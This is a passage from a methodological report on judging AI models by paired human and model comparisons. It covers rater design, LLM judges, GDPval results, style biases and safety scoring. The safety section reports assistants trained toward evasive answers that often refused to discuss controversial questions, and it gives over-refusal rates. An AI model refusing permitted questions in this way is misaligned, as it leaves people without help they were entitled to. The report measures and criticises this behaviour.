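With six models there are only 15 pairs, so it makes sense to collect them all. Having every pair also lets researchers count circular triads and check whether the Bradley–Terry model fits. With 50 items there are 1,225 pairs, and covering them all takes a long time. In Zhao and colleagues' study, experts spent about 108 hours in total on comparisons, even though they judged only 612 pairs for each type of painting.

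To justify using half the pairs, Zhao and colleagues had a vision-language model judge all 1,225 and then discarded some at random. With 612 pairs left, the scores correlated at 0.99 with those from the full set. The half is again part of the full set, but that overlap alone would have produced a correlation of only about 0.71 if the judgments were unrelated to one another. The result supports using half the pairs, but the test did not measure how much the scores depend on the choice of raters, because one model made all the judgments.

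If the organiser leaves pairs out, every item should appear about equally often, and short chains of comparisons should connect any two items. In the painting study, whenever the experts hadn't compared two paintings directly, they had compared both with some third painting. Random pairing usually achieves this once each item has the number of appearances recommended earlier, and it avoids the inflated reliability that adaptive pairing can cause.

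### Wording the question

A better question can raise agreement more than extra raters can. Eldesokey and colleagues asked six annotators to rate visual defects in images from 1 to 5 and got a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39. When the same people marked the defective areas with a brush, alpha rose to 0.82. On questions about famous landmarks and artistic styles, 63% of answers were "unsure", and showing reference pictures cut that to 2.5%.

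But higher agreement doesn't guarantee a more useful ranking. The four models in the final evaluation scored between 0.995 and 0.998 out of 1 on the brush measure. The annotators could agree closely about where the defects were, but the defects were too small to separate the models.

Raters may also answer a general question differently if they have just answered detailed ones. Anand and colleagues therefore asked for an overall preference first and locked it before showing raters questions about six qualities, such as pronunciation and background noise. This way, the overall choice reflects a listener's immediate reaction, although listeners may give the later answers partly to justify that choice.

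### Forced choices and ties

Forcing a choice gets some information from every vote, and it did better in the simulations described earlier. The argument for allowing ties is that some outputs are equivalent and raters may resent having to invent a preference. Anand and colleagues let listeners answer "both good" or "both bad", which records whether either output was acceptable, information that a paired-comparison scale otherwise loses.

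A drawback of allowing ties is that raters use them very differently. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 26%, and experts who gave more ties agreed less with their panel. A rater who declares a tie on a quarter of the pairs also has less influence on the order than one who always chooses. An organiser who wants to know both which output is better and whether each is good enough to use can force a choice and then ask the second question separately.

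### Left and right, and hidden names

If a rater chooses the left-hand answer 60% of the time when two models are equally good, always placing model A on the left gives it a lead of 0.4 logits. Random placement prevents this because the rater's habit then helps each model about equally often, but choices made out of habit still add noise and make real gaps look smaller. With few votes, showing each pair of models in each arrangement exactly half the time is better than relying on chance.

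The organiser should also record how the program places the two items in each pair. All of Zhao and colleagues' 15 experts chose painting A more often than painting B, and one did so on 70% of pairs. Either the experts favoured position A or the better paintings appeared there more often. Knowing that the program had placed the paintings at random would make the first explanation more likely.

Raters shouldn't know which model produced which output, since a famous name may influence them. Removing the label isn't always enough, because a chatbot may mention its maker, an image may have a watermark, or a developer who tests a model every day may recognise its style. To check whether the names were really hidden, the organiser can ask raters at the end to guess which model was which.

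### Repeated pairs and several outputs

Zhao and colleagues showed each expert 30 pairs twice, which added about 5% to the work. The experts repeated their earlier choice between 78% and 93% of the time. At least ten other pairs came between the two showings. At under half a minute per pair, that gap may have been only a few minutes, so some experts may have remembered their answers. Showing the repeats on another day would be a stricter test.

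Generating several outputs per prompt, as *WorldJen* proposed, helps to separate bad luck from real weakness, but using more prompts is a more efficient way to measure an overall gap. Suppose half of the variance between prompts (0.64 in the example) comes from luck with single outputs. With 50 prompts and two outputs per model, prompts contribute (0.32 + 0.32/2) / 50 = 0.0096 to the variance of the estimated gap. With the same number of outputs spread over 100 prompts, they contribute only 0.64 / 100 = 0.0064. Several outputs per prompt are the better choice only if good prompts are scarce or readers want to know how the models do on particular ones.

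### Recording who judged what

A table of wins and losses is enough to compute scores, but not to estimate most of the errors described in this report. That requires a separate row for each vote, recording an anonymous rater code, the prompt, the two outputs, their positions, the choice and the time. With these records, anyone can fit each rater's votes separately, split the panel in half, resample the prompts or remove a suspicious rater. The records take up almost no space, and researchers can't recover them after discarding them.

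Readers outside the project need the same data. Zhao and colleagues plan to release every expert's individual judgments without names. In a panel of five colleagues, replacing names with codes may not hide who the raters are, so before the study starts, the organiser should get their permission to release the judgments.

### Language models as extra raters

A language model can also choose between two outputs, and it can do so thousands of times for less than a few human raters would cost. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, collected hundreds of thousands of such judgments with a small, cheap model. The organiser can therefore make the numbers of prompts and votes in the planning formula as large as they like, but the number of raters remains a problem because ten language models can't be counted as ten independent people.

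*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 items with known answers. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item should have fooled all nine. In fact, all nine were wrong on 51. The effective number of judges follows from the average correlation between their errors, which was 0.39:

effective judges = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

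Adding more judges of the same kind barely helps. However many there are, the effective number can't exceed 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. The judges still shared errors when they came from different model families, or when the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training varied. Treating 1,000 votes from ten judges on 100 pairs as independent would make the standard error about 40% too small, enough to make an uncertain difference look clear.

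The effective number doesn't account for bias that all the judges share. If they all like long answers more than people do, they will favour the wordier model on every prompt. More prompts make the estimate more precise, but a bias of 0.3 logits in the gap between two models stays at 0.3 however many judges and prompts there are. Differences between human raters, by contrast, average out as the panel grows.

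### Weighting the judges

Some methods try to find out which language-model judges deserve the most weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k chooses i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

A judge with a high γ nearly always picks the item with the higher score, while a judge with a γ near zero picks almost at random. The program estimates the γs together with the scores, so it needs a record of which judge made each choice.

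Xu and colleagues argue that if judges differ in this way, giving them equal weight can make a ranking "more confidently wrong" as data accumulate. In their simulations, the ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew. Suppose one judge has a γ of 2 and another 0.5. For a true gap of 1 logit, they choose the better item 88% and 62% of the time. The average is 75%, from which the ordinary model would infer a gap of 1.1 logits. For a true gap of 2 logits, the average is 86%, and the inferred gap is 1.8. The model underestimates the larger gap relative to the smaller one, and more comparisons narrow the interval around the wrong value.

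In this model, the error affects distances more than order. If every judge compares every pair equally often, the better item still wins more often in the long run, so the ranking is correct. The order can be wrong when careful judges compare some pairs and careless judges compare others.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same model, but with each judge's stated probabilities instead of its choices. To correct for position, it asks every question in both orders and averages the two probabilities. If a judge gives A a 70% chance when A comes first and 50% when it comes second, the model uses 60%. On standard tests of machine-written text, this method ranked the texts better than simple averaging did, and the judges it estimated to be most reliable also tended to produce the fewest circular triads.

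Neither method needs human votes, which is convenient but also the main limitation. As with the weighting of human raters discussed earlier, a judge gets a high weight by agreeing with the common ranking, and Xu and colleagues say that γ doesn't measure objective correctness. If most of the judges favour long answers, the methods will give the most weight to those that do so most consistently, and only people can reveal that bias.

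### Calibrating judges with a few human votes

The simplest way to combine human and language model judgments is to measure the model's error on a sample and subtract it. Suppose a language model compares A and B on 2,000 prompts and prefers A on 62% of them. People judge 200 of the same prompts and prefer A on 54%, while the model prefers A on 61% of those 200. The model overstates A's win rate by 7 points on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 prompts is 55%.

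The gain in precision depends on how well the language-model judge predicts individual human votes. For two evenly matched models and a very large number of prompts, a judge that agrees with a human vote 90% of the time can make each human vote as informative as about 2.8 votes without a judge, if the correction is weighted optimally. At 75% agreement the figure is 1.3 votes, and at 67% it is only 1.1. Human raters in *WorldJen* and the PADMÉ panels agreed with each other only about 67% of the time, and a judge can't be expected to do much better. For close models, a judge therefore saves few human votes in estimating the overall gap.

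Maia Polo and colleagues aim at something harder, which is how the models compare on particular kinds of prompt. Their method works in two steps:

1. A program fits a statistical model to the automatic ratings. It describes each AI model by its strength in ten hidden skills and each prompt by how much it demands of each skill.
2. The program then keeps these descriptions fixed and uses the human votes only to learn how much people care about each skill.

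The second step has little left to estimate, so it needs few human votes. On Gecko, a benchmark with about 1,000 prompts for image generators, 10% of the human votes, or fewer than two per prompt, were enough to separate some of the four models within single categories of prompt. The method also predicted roughly how a model would do against the others without any human votes on that model's outputs.

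Ten percent of Gecko's votes is still about 1,800, more than many small panels collect. More importantly, the method treats "the human" as a single rater, so its intervals include the uncertainty from having few votes but leave out the uncertainty from having few raters. The automatic ratings therefore help with the prompt and vote parts of the planning formula, but not the rater part. If the SD between raters is 0.3 logits, 1,800 votes from two people leave a standard error of at least 0.21 for a claim about people in general, while the same number from ten people can bring it down to about 0.09.

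## What a score supports about capability

A rating gap estimates how often people like the raters would prefer one model's output to another's on similar prompts. A 50-point lead means the higher-rated model wins about 57% of comparisons, and a 100-point lead means it wins 64%.

The same gap in scores can reflect very different gaps in ability. Suppose model A solves the hardest tenth of the prompts, model B fails all of those, and the two are otherwise evenly matched. If raters notice every failure, A wins all the hard prompts and half of the rest, or 55% in total, which gives it a lead of 35 points. A would have the same lead if it could do nothing that B can't, but its slightly nicer tone won 55% of votes on every prompt.

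A vote also doesn't record how bad an answer is, so a terrible answer loses one vote, just as a slightly weaker one does. In one automated test, Levtsov and Ustalov appended long random strings to 5% of the outputs of text generators. Two measures of distance from the correct text ranked the damaged versions near the bottom, but the paired-comparison ranking hardly changed. A model that produces garbage 5% of the time and otherwise equals its rival still wins 47.5% of comparisons and trails by only 17 points.

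The scale has no zero point, so scoring higher than another model is not evidence that a model can do the task. If two models both fail to prove a theorem, raters may still prefer the neater attempt, and the model that wrote it will score higher.

### Putting a human expert on the scale

A reference item gives the scale one point that readers can interpret. In OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the reference for each task is a professional's finished work. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Examples include a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025).

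Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times. Three professionals from the relevant occupation then compared each attempt with the human's work, without being told which was which. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took over an hour on average.

Two graders of the same attempt agreed 70.8% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one chose a tie and the other a winner. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, because graders could more easily tell their work from the expert's and seldom preferred it. Agreement was therefore probably below average for models close to the expert's level.

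Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. One sentence in the paper describes this as just over half of the tasks, but it is just under half. Later figures are much higher. The GPT-5.2 figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*, and the other recent figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

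| Model | Wins or ties against the expert |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

The rise from 47.6% to 84.9% is a reliable measure of progress only if the same kind of grader judged every model. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader, which agreed with human graders 65.7% of the time and did worse when grading work by capable OpenAI models. They recommend using human experts instead.

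OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. In November 2026 the company reported results on GDPval v2, an internal follow-up built from longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on that test. The new results can't extend the table because GDPval v2 uses different tasks.

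Without the expert, the same tasks yield only a relative score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, adapted GDPval into a rating scale on which GPT-6 Astra is about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap predicts that Astra's work would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's, but it doesn't show how much of either model's work is usable. The company's test of reasoning over professional documents uses fixed criteria. Astra met all of them on 31% of attempts and Sol on 27%, so Astra did better on this test, but both models missed at least one criterion on most attempts.

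### What a win rate near 50% shows

OpenAI's chart, as The Decoder reproduces it, marks the expert's level with a line at 50%. That line is too low because the measure counts ties as wins. If a model and an expert are equally good and graders declare a tie 20% of the time, the model wins 40% of comparisons and ties 20%, so it scores 60%. An equally good model scores 50% plus half the share of ties, so Claude Opus 4.1 was further behind the experts than its score of 47.6% suggests.

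The margin of error is also wider than it would be for 1,980 independent comparisons, because nine comparisons share each task and the same piece of human work. With independent comparisons, the 95% margin around 47.6% would be about ±2 percentage points. If the nine verdicts on each task were always identical, it would be about ±7. For a single occupation, which has only five tasks, the margin could exceed ±40 points, so a claim that a model matches accountants or nurses needs many more tasks.

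A win means that a grader preferred the model's work to one professional's attempt, which may itself have been poor. A loss doesn't mean that the work was useless, either. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the work with which GPT-5 had lost:

| Verdict on GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Better than the human's work after all | 23% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human's | about 48% |
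| Bad | about 26% |
| Catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis | about 3% |

About 70% of the ratings therefore described work that someone could have used. Yet *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, treats the share of wins and ties as the rate of task success. A small AI model judges each comparison, and the study credits a win or tie with the task's dollar value and a loss with nothing. This method counts a spreadsheet as worthless if it is slightly weaker than the one it is compared with, and counts a model as successful even if it only ties with a bad competitor.

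Patwardhan and colleagues estimate time savings more cautiously. They imagine a professional who lets GPT-5 try first, reviews the result, and redoes the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough, which they assume happens 61% of the time. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, the review 109 minutes, and doing the task from scratch 404 minutes. The average is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast as without help, even though GPT-5 alone is about 90 times as fast as the professional. With GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, the professional would be slower than without help. The estimate leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the review misses.

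GDPval also covers only part of a job. Its tasks come with complete instructions and don't require proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or conversations with colleagues. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. So a score of 84.9% doesn't mean that a model can do 84.9% of a job.

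The same generation of models can look weak on harder tasks scored by a different method. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in fields such as chip design, biology and law, and the best model scored 12%. They think it is a mistake to base a general benchmark on occupations' share of the economy. The two results are compatible, because a model can match professionals on most tasks in one set and fail most tasks in another.

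To find out whether a model is good enough, an organiser can add a different kind of reference item, an answer that experts consider barely acceptable. A model that beats this answer 90% of the time on a range of prompts is probably usable on most of them, but a win rate of 50% is too low, even if the model ranks above the others.

### When raters can recognise success

Votes measure capability only to the extent that raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Most people can see whether a poem rhymes or a web page loads, but few can spot a misquoted statute or a subtle error in a proof without checking. Raters may also prefer a wrong answer that sounds confident to a correct one that sounds hesitant.

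Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 60%, with independent errors. A alone is right on 32% of questions and B alone on 12%, so exactly one model is right on 44%. If raters notice the mistake, they choose the correct answer. Otherwise they choose by style, and they prefer B's style 60% of the time.

| Share of such mistakes that raters notice | A's win rate | A's lead in rating points |
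|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 31 |
| Half | 47% | −19 |
| None | 40% | −70 |

The more accurate model ranks second if raters miss half of the mistakes. More votes would only make the wrong order look more certain.

GDPval's graders had relevant experience, the source files and more than an hour for each comparison, so they could check a lot. But expertise alone may not be enough, since the law examiners described earlier often favoured readable papers over well-reasoned ones.

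Pairs with a planted error, like the damaged scripts Zhang and Su used to check their raters, can also show how well a panel notices errors. If raters choose the correct answer in only 55% of these pairs, their votes on the remaining pairs are weak evidence of accuracy. The planted errors should resemble mistakes the models actually make, because a panel that catches misspelled names may still miss a wrong dosage.

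### Votes for length, formatting and confidence

GDPval shows how much presentation can affect a score. Over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to check its files, convert pages to images and look at them. The squares disappeared, and the share of slide files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points, which is about 35 rating points when the win rate is near 50%. Checking files is a useful skill, so the gain reflects a real improvement, but the model's knowledge of accounting or law did not change.

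Claude Opus 4.1's top place in the original study also depended partly on appearance. Claude stood out for layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy, which meant following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude lost most often because it hadn't followed instructions. GPT-5 led on plain text, and Claude led on every other type of file. A reader who needs correct figures might sensibly choose GPT-5, even though it ranked lower overall.

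Style can also reveal which model wrote an answer. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the text unchanged, so graders may have guessed which model they were grading.

Comparisons can also reward excessive confidence. Levtsov and Ustalov compared programs that label texts, and the program whose output was closer to the correct label won each comparison. Suppose program X always gives a probability of 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. Program Y always gives its answer a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time. Whenever X is right, its output matches the label exactly and beats Y's, so X wins 80% of comparisons despite making twice as many mistakes. In a test on film reviews, a program with extreme confidence scores came first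 in the Bradley–Terry ranking this way, although others did better on a standard measure of accuracy. Human voters don't see probabilities, but they may similarly favour a model whose tone never admits doubt.

A leaderboard can try to remove the effect of style by adding it to the model of the votes. For length, the formula becomes

log-odds that i beats j = sᵢ − sⱼ + β × (length of i's answer − length of j's answer)

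The program estimates β, the effect of answer length, together with the scores. Suppose β is 0.2 logits per 100 words, and model A leads model B by 0.5 logits (87 points) with answers that average 200 words longer. Length accounts for about 0.4 logits of that lead, so the adjusted lead is about 0.1 logits (17 points). The organiser can add terms for headings, lists and bold type.

The adjusted score estimates how the models would compare if their answers were equally long, which is not always the more useful comparison. If A's answers are longer because they include a step that B leaves out, the adjustment takes away credit that A deserves. The votes also can't separate length from quality if A's answers are always longer by about the same amount, and the formula can't correct for anything that nobody has measured, such as flattery or an authoritative tone. One of the five raters may love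 long answers and another hate them, in which case a single β describes neither rater's preference. Publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted scores lets readers see how much of a lead depends on style.

### Choosing which version to enter

A developer can also raise a score by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, purely by luck. A rival that enters one equally good model gets no such advantage. Luck of this size can change the ranking when scores are close. In the Chatbot Arena data described earlier, deleting two votes was enough to change the leader.

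Scoring the chosen version again with new votes removes only the part of its advantage that came from luck. Suppose the ten versions differ in style, which gives their true scores on the site a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest-scoring version then scores about 34 points above the average version. About 28 of those points would remain in a second test, because voters on that site prefer its style. If all ten versions solve the same problems, those 28 points are weak evidence of capability.

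*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises Chatbot Arena for systematic problems that make its rankings less reliable. It suggests that some of these problems emerged gradually through design choices and "concessions to certain large providers". The paper acknowledges that the site began as an academic project and that its organisers have faced heavy demands to add models from many companies. It also argues that reasonable changes could restore scientific accuracy, and its authors sent the organisers their recommendations before publication.

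Publishing the score of every version tested, including those the developer withdraws, would help on any leaderboard. Readers could then see whether a score came from the only version tested or the best of ten. A small private study can do the equivalent by fixing its list of models and their settings before anyone votes.

### Attractive images and faithful ones

Eldesokey and colleagues point out that comparisons of overall appeal give little indication of what drove a preference. For example, a request for three red cups on a blue table can produce a beautiful picture of four cups. If the organiser asks only which image is better, some raters will choose that picture for its beauty and others will reject it because it has the wrong number of cups.

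Suppose an image model wins 60% of votes on that general question, a lead of 70 points. It might win 68% when raters judge only attractiveness and 42% when they judge only whether the image follows the prompt. An advertiser who wants striking pictures and a publisher who needs accurate diagrams would then want different models. Even raters told to judge only faithfulness to the prompt, as *WorldJen*'s were, may be lenient about mistakes in a beautiful video. Having different people judge attractiveness and faithfulness would reduce that risk.

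A checklist is often better than a paired comparison for measuring how well an image follows its prompt. Eldesokey and colleagues use a language model to turn each prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contains a car and, if so, whether the car is red. The score is the share of requirements that the image meets, and zero means it meets none, so such scores can support the claim that a model usually gets colours right.

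Narrower questions also raised agreement. When six annotators judged whether the writing in an image was correct, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63 when they answered yes or no, 0.81 when they gave a rating from 1 to 5, and 0.89 when they marked each word separately. Attractiveness is harder to break down, and paired comparison suits it better.

### Linking the scores of two panels

Two panels' scores have separate zero points, so comparing them requires at least one item that both panels judged. With two or more shared items, we can also check whether the difference between the panels' scores is about the same for each item.

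Suppose a second panel compares models B and D from the invented study with two new models, G and H. The second study's scores also sum to zero.

| Model | First panel | Second panel | Second panel's score after linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | – | – |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| D | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.05 |
| G | – | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| H | – | −0.7 | −0.45 |

1. Find how much higher each shared model scores on the first scale. B scores 0.3 higher and D 0.2 higher.
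2. Average the two differences, which gives 0.25.
3. Add 0.25 to every score from the second panel.

G's score becomes 1.05, which is 0.15 above A's, although its original score was lower than A's.

Linking the two studies adds error. If the gap between two models in the same study has a standard error of 0.13 logits, the gap between A and G has a standard error of about 0.16, or 0.18 with only one shared model. G's lead is therefore smaller than its standard error, which accounts only for chance in the votes, not for differences between the panels.

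The shared models also provide a check on the link. B leads D by 0.6 logits with the first panel and by 0.5 with the second, which is close enough. If D had led B by a wide margin in the second study, the panels or their prompts would have differed too much for any shift to put them on one scale. A panel that chooses more randomly will produce smaller gaps between all the models. Stretching the second scale to make the gap between B and D equal 0.6 would put G at 1.22 instead of 1.05, but two shared models aren't enough to tell whether the scale needs stretching or the difference arose by chance. Four or five, spread from weak to strong, would give a better idea.

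The shared models must be the same in both studies, including their version and settings. If a developer updated a chatbot between the studies, it is a different item, even if it kept its name.

### Work without an answer key

Despite these limits, paired comparison is often the best method available, because much of what people ask of chatbots has no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used GPT-4o to sort real chatbot requests into 26,070 that were open to many good answers and 8,817 that had only one. Of the open requests, 58% were for creative writing, the largest category, and 15% were for ideas. Pleasing readers is a large part of writing a slogan or a short story, so their choices measure success more directly than an answer key would. Levtsov and Ustalov likewise found comparisons especially useful for generated text, where quality is hard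 to define.

On such requests, a small gap in scores can mean that two models write nearly the same thing. Jiang and colleagues found that different models often gave very similar answers, and two versions of the Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a social media page. When two answers are interchangeable, each wins about half the votes. If 40% of prompts produce such pairs and one model wins 70% of the others, it wins 62% overall, and replacing those prompts with more demanding ones would widen its lead.

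People also disagree about open-ended work. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people to judge each pair of answers, the judges often split. A panel of five may not reveal such a split. If 60% of people prefer one story and 40% the other, most of a randomly chosen panel of five will prefer the less popular story about 32% of the time.

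## What a score supports about safety

From 2021 to 2023, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used paired comparisons to test whether new training methods made chatbots safer. It now uses a different kind of measurement, reporting how often its models give harmful answers.

### Harmlessness scores

The first of these scales measured helpfulness and honesty, not harm. For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, chatted with two models at once and chose the more helpful and honest reply. The researchers used about 6,000 of these comparisons to give each model an Elo score. They measured harm separately, with an automatic detector of toxic language and about 50 pairs of answers they had written themselves.

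*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) added a separate question about harm. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful of two replies. The study reported that models trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke than models also trained to be harmless, which remained very helpful.

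It was essential to ask about harm separately, because a general preference score can rank the more harmful model higher. When someone asks for help with a crime, for example, the more helpful reply is usually the more harmful one. Programs trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices showed the same conflict: a program trained mainly on one question did much worse than chance on the other.

The harmlessness scores also depended on how raters treated refusals. Crowdworkers in this study rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. In the next study, *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model using a short list of written principles and told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. They concluded that the new model was less harmful than earlier ones at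 the same level of helpfulness. They attributed the narrower gap in harmlessness scores between the two older kinds of model to the new instruction.

An instruction about how to choose between two harmless replies can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a blunt model gives harmful replies to 20% of requests, a cautious model never does, and raters always prefer a harmless reply to a harmful one. If raters choose at random when both replies are harmless, the cautious model wins 60% of comparisons. If they follow the instruction and prefer the blunt model's reply in 70% of the comparisons where both are harmless, the cautious model wins only 44% overall, so the more harmful model gets the higher harmlessness score.

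*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports a similar case. A model trained without helpfulness data became evasive as training continued, and its harmlessness score fell because crowdworkers were told to penalise evasion. A reader who saw only the score might think the model had become more dangerous.

*Safe RLHF* (2023), a study of another training method, reported that its trained model scored 238 points higher on harmlessness than the starting model when people judged and 268 points higher when GPT-4 judged. A lead of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons. That could happen if the starting model gave harmful replies to 60% of requests and the trained model gave none. It could also happen if both models gave harmful replies to every request but the trained model's were usually a little milder.

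Anthropic's more recent reports give rates instead. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's rules, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic counts refusals of harmless requests separately, so a model can't improve both figures by refusing everything. For Claude Opus 5, the company again reported both kinds of rate, along with behaviour in longer conversations.

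A rate depends on the requests in the test. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on another Anthropic model, calls the test of harmful requests saturated because the harmless response rate had reached 99.78%. It focuses more on refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5. A single harmlessness score would have combined these two changes.

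### A large panel of clinicians

A panel of five may be too small to judge safety, but *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger one. It analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries. The clinicians chose the better of two answers to a medical question without knowing which models had written them. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several qualities, including harmlessness and accuracy. The study counts a rating of −1 or −2 as a failure, meaning that the answer could mislead or endanger someone.

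The paper describes 13 models but lists results for 12. The scores in the table come from the Bradley–Terry model.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
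| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Someone who chose a medical chatbot by its preference score would have picked the model whose answers clinicians most often rated as harmful. The third most preferred model had the lowest rate of harmful answers.

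A figure in the paper gives a rank correlation of −0.64 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the published table doesn't support that number. Recalculating from the table's 12 failure rates gives about 0.06, or almost no relationship. This is still consistent with the paper's main claim that preference is not a good proxy for safety, but 12 models are too few to confirm it. The 95% interval runs from about −0.53 to 0.62, and leaving out GPT-OSS alone raises the correlation to 0.38, with preferred models failing less often.

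The models also faced different tasks, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge. Some interpreted images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 34.8% of the time and GPT-4o 53.3%. Hard questions raise the failure rates of the models that answer them but don't lower their preference scores, because one of the two answers still wins each comparison. Even if clinicians always chose the safer answer, a model that often received ECGs could have both a high score and a high failure rate. GPT-OSS received no images, so they can't explain its failures, but it may have had harder written questions.

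The choices within each pair avoid this problem because both models answered the same question. For 5,168 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues had complete ratings of both answers. They report how often the chosen answer was rated worse than the rejected one, and how often it was rated no better. The rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| Quality | Chosen answer rated better | Same rating | Chosen answer rated worse |
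|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When two answers had different harmlessness ratings, clinicians chose the safer one about 93% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that 46% of votes carry no positive signal about harmlessness, because the chosen answer was no safer than the other, but most of those votes were between answers with equal ratings, where there was no safer answer to choose. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety qualities.

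This result is much better than the paper's title suggests, but it may overstate how well the clinicians did. The same person chose between the answers and rated them, so someone who liked an answer overall may have rated everything about it more highly. When two answers had equal safety ratings, other qualities decided the vote, which is still a problem for anyone who reads the scale as a measure of safety.

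To find out which qualities mattered, the researchers tried to predict the clinicians' choices from three groups of features. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the predictions are no better than coin tosses and approaches 1 when they are confident and correct.

| Features used to predict the choice | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Ratings of accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
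| Length, and ratings of clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing, or urging the user to seek care | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

The paper concludes that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does. But the first two groups overlap heavily, because 0.551 and 0.588 sum to far more than 0.731. Accurate answers are often clear and complete too, so the votes can't show which quality the clinician cared about. Completeness also isn't always a surface feature in medicine, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign can be dangerous.

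Answer length is a clearer concern. Winning answers tended to be longer, and the harmlessness failure rate was 49.7% for long answers but 22.6% for short ones. Some of this difference may arise because difficult cases need longer answers. The rates themselves are also uncertain. Even the lower one exceeds every model's failure rate in the main table, so the paper must have counted failures differently in the two places.

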